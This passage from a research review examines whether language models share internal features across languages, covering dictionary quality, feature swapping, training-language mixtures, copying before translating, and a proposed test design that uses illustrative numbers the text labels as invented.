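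The quality of the dictionary can also affect whether features appear to be shared across languages. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports that no feature in a Llama model was exclusive to one language. The Llama dictionaries reproduced the model's representations poorly, with fidelity scores of 0.26 to 0.55, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for the Gemma dictionaries. The researchers attribute the result to the dictionaries, not to the model.

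### Swapping shared features between languages

If a feature means the same thing in two languages, a model should be able to use the feature's value from one language while processing the other. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with school mathematics problems that five models had solved correctly in six languages. For example, they took the features active in both the German and the Chinese solution to a problem, replaced their German values with the Chinese ones while the model processed the German text, and measured how much its next-token prediction changed.

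The share of active features common to two languages was 87–96% in Gemma and 4–6% in Llama. In the two Qwen models, it rose from 11–15% in the earlier layers tested to 50–62% in the later ones. Some of this variation may come from the dictionaries, because Bogdanov and Huang trained them on the solutions, and Llama had solved only 60 problems in all six languages.

They also trained a second set of dictionaries to give similar descriptions of the same problem in different languages. This raised similarity at nearly every layer but didn't reliably make the features more interchangeable. Swaps became less disruptive at all 25 layers tested in the Qwen models, but more disruptive at all 16 in Gemma. In Llama, where similarity rose the most, they became less disruptive at only 7 of 17. A feature can therefore be active in both languages without having the same effect in each.

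Still, swapping in values from the same problem usually disrupted the model less than swapping in random values or values from a different problem, so the features carried some common information. It is less clear how much of that information concerned mathematical meaning. The problems were translations of one another, although the models wrote each solution separately. Solutions in all six languages also contain many of the same digits and symbols, and Bogdanov and Huang didn't separate features for those from features for ideas.

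### Changing the mixture of languages

All these studies used models that had already been trained. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20% to 90% of the training text, depending on the model. Another model's text had equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

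They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the languages. If p_l is the share of its active passages that are in language l, the score is

H = −(1/log 5) Σ p_l log p_l.

A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, one active equally often in French and German scores 0.43, and one active equally often in all five languages scores 1.

In every mixture, the scores were highest in the middle layers and lower near the input and output. The model trained without English had the same pattern, so English isn't needed as a hub between the other languages. But this result doesn't test whether the shared features come from the main links between languages in the training text, such as shared tokens and translations. All the models used one token list for all their languages, and German and French share many tokens with or without English. The researchers used ordinary web text,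 which can contain translations. They also trained a set of smaller models on children's stories translated into all five languages, which controls for parallel text even less.

Like Leino and Tiedemann's count of language-neutral neurons, the score doesn't measure shared meaning, since a feature for commas would score close to 1. Harrasse and colleagues partly address this by tracing the computation for particular prompts. They found groups of features in the middle layers that responded to several languages.

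The paper calls the shared space a property of the architecture, but its results don't establish this, because all the models in the main comparison had the same architecture and similar sources of text. The mix of languages in the training text affected some details. As the share of English rose, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones increased from 77% to 84%.

### Neurons that become shared

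Versions of a model saved during training can show when sharing begins. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, examined such versions of BLOOM, a multilingual model, at two sizes, 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they collected English Wikipedia sentences with and without the concept and machine-translated them. They then found the 500 neurons in each language whose activity best distinguished the two groups of sentences.

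By the end of training, about a sixth of the top 500 neurons were the same in any two languages. The smaller model has roughly 100,000 neurons of the kind examined, so two random sets of 500 would share only about 0.5%. The overlap developed mostly in the middle layers. Early in training, the best neurons for a concept were concentrated in the first layer, which mainly reflects the tokens, but few were shared across languages.

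Riemenschneider and Frank also set the Spanish earthquake neurons to their typical values and let the model write freely. At 10,000 training steps, it wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. At 400,000, it still wrote about earthquakes, but usually in English. The neurons had evidently come to represent the concept more than the language.

The translated sentences could make the overlap look larger than it is. Sentences about earthquakes contain magnitudes, dates and place names, and machine translation carries these over into every language. A neuron that responded to numbers like 8.4 could then be counted as an earthquake neuron in both Spanish and Chinese. Using sentences written independently in each language would reduce this problem.

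Shared tokens also seem to influence which neurons languages share. Languages in the Latin alphabet resembled one another more than they resembled languages in other alphabets, even though they included unrelated languages such as Basque, Vietnamese and Zulu. But shared tokens do not seem to be necessary, because Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, which are related, had similar neurons despite using four different scripts.

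### Copying first, translating later

*Copy First, Translate Later*, by Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), separates word pairs that share tokens from pairs that don't. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 37 billion tokens of text in nine languages, with English making up half of the tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens. They tested it on 7,200 word pairs in 72 translation directions. In 77.1% of the pairs the words had no tokens in common, in 18.5% they shared some, and in 4.4% copying the word was correct.

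The model learned to copy first. Between 7 and 15 billion training tokens, up to 56% of its answers were wrong because it had copied the word or one of the examples in the prompt. When asked for the French translation of the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), it copied "irr" and continued with "irréparable". It first translated words that share no tokens with their translations at around 11 billion training tokens. By the end of training, it translated 32.1% of all the word pairs correctly.

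Körner and colleagues tested when the middle layers became useful for translation by inserting middle layers from earlier versions of the model between the bottom and top layers of the final version. With middle layers from about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final version's accuracy. Most later progress therefore came from the other layers.

They also weakened the parts of the lowest three layers that promoted copying. The final model then made 964 exact copies instead of 2,203, while translation accuracy fell by less than 4 points, with most of the loss on words it could translate by copying. So the final model doesn't need to copy tokens to translate. This is some of the best evidence that a large part of what languages share inside a model is more than matching spellings.

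All nine languages used one token list, and the model learned language pairs with some shared tokens earlier and faster. Shared tokens may have helped the model develop a system that no longer depended on them, so the result doesn't show that it could have learned to translate without them.

The role of translations in the training text is harder to judge. Körner and colleagues counted how often each word appeared, and how often within 150 characters of its translation. Together, these counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the model first translated a word correctly. The second count accounted for 37.3% of that, or about 3% of the total.

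This low figure suggests that dictionary-like text doesn't determine when the model learns most words. But on a translated page, a word can be thousands of characters from its translation, and the count would not include that pair. The date of the first correct answer is also an unreliable measure of when the model learned a word. The model translated 57.8% of the pairs correctly at some point, but it later got many of them wrong.

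The researchers think that accidental translations matter more than one would expect from their number. As a first test, they wrote short sentences, had programs translate them, and estimated how training on these translations would have affected copying and translating at different stages. The estimates support their idea, but they only show what translations could do. Because the researchers made up the text, the estimates don't measure how much effect the translations in the corpus had.

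### How to score a feature for artifacts

These studies suggest a more direct way to measure how much a shared feature depends on links between the languages in the training text. A researcher would take features that respond to a concept in English and record how often they respond to the same concept in independently written German. The researcher would group the concepts by whether their names share tokens, as "hotel" and "Hotel" do but "dog" and "Hund" don't, and by how often they appear in translated passages of the training text. The percentages below are invented.

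| Names in English and German | Rare in translations | Common in translations |
|---|---|---|
| Share tokens | 60% | 75% |
| Share no tokens | 45% | 60% |

In this example, sharing tokens adds 15 points, and so does being common in translations. Concepts with shared names can also be common in translations, as hotels, taxis and airports are on travel pages. Suppose 80% of the concepts with shared names are common in translations, compared with 20% of the others. The average is then 72% for concepts with shared names and 48% for the others. A researcher who ignored translations would attribute all 24 points of the difference to shared tokens, instead of 15.

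The 45% in the bottom left is the most interesting figure because neither tie contributes much to it. If the features responded to only 5% of unrelated German sentences, that would leave 40 percentage points unexplained. The structure of the world could produce that difference, but so could comparable text or similar grammar.

A weakness of this comparison is that hotels and dogs are different kinds of thing. International words often name modern inventions, which may be more alike from country to country. Serbian offers a way around this. The Serbian word for a film is "film" in Latin letters, exactly as in English, but "филм" in Cyrillic. The word for a book, "knjiga" or "књига", resembles the English word in neither alphabet. Take a feature that responds to creative works in English, and let h(w) be the share of Serbian sentences containing the word w on which it is active. Its artifact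 score would be

A = [h(film) − h(филм)] − [h(knjiga) − h(књига)].

If the four rates were 90%, 70%, 75% and 65%, the score would be 20 − 10 = 10 points. Subtracting the result for books removes the general disadvantage of Cyrillic that Karne found. A real test would need many such words, matched for how common they are in ordinary text and in translations. It would also have to exclude misleading words such as "hotel", whose Cyrillic form, "хотел", is also the Russian word for "wanted".

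Choosing the language pairs requires a sensible measure of token overlap. Kallini and colleagues' count of every token that occurs even once in both languages would be too broad. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) instead weights tokens by frequency and corrects for rare tokens, punctuation, code-switching and the size of each corpus. A common frequency-weighted measure is

Σ min(aₜ, bₜ) / Σ max(aₜ, bₜ),

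where aₜ and bₜ are the frequencies of token t in the two languages. A token that is common in one language and very rare in the other then adds almost nothing to the overlap.

Researchers have already carried out several parts of this design, but none of the studies described here combined them.

| Part of the design | Closest existing work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence in two alphabets | Karne | Separating words spelled as in English from other words |
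| Words sorted by shared tokens | Körner and colleagues | Individual features, since the test was translation |
| Frequency in translations | Körner and colleagues | Translations more than 150 characters away |
| Neurons or features for the same concept in many languages | Riemenschneider and Frank | Independently written sentences |
| Swapping a feature's values between languages | Bogdanov and Huang | Separating digits and symbols from other content |

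Even a complete version of this test would compare words that also differ in other ways. A stronger test would train dictionaries on two models that differ only in one tie between languages. Shao and colleagues' models are good candidates, because removing mixed-language documents made them worse at matching single words. If features for words with no shared tokens responded less across languages in the model trained without those documents, the cause would be the missing documents and not some peculiarity of the words.
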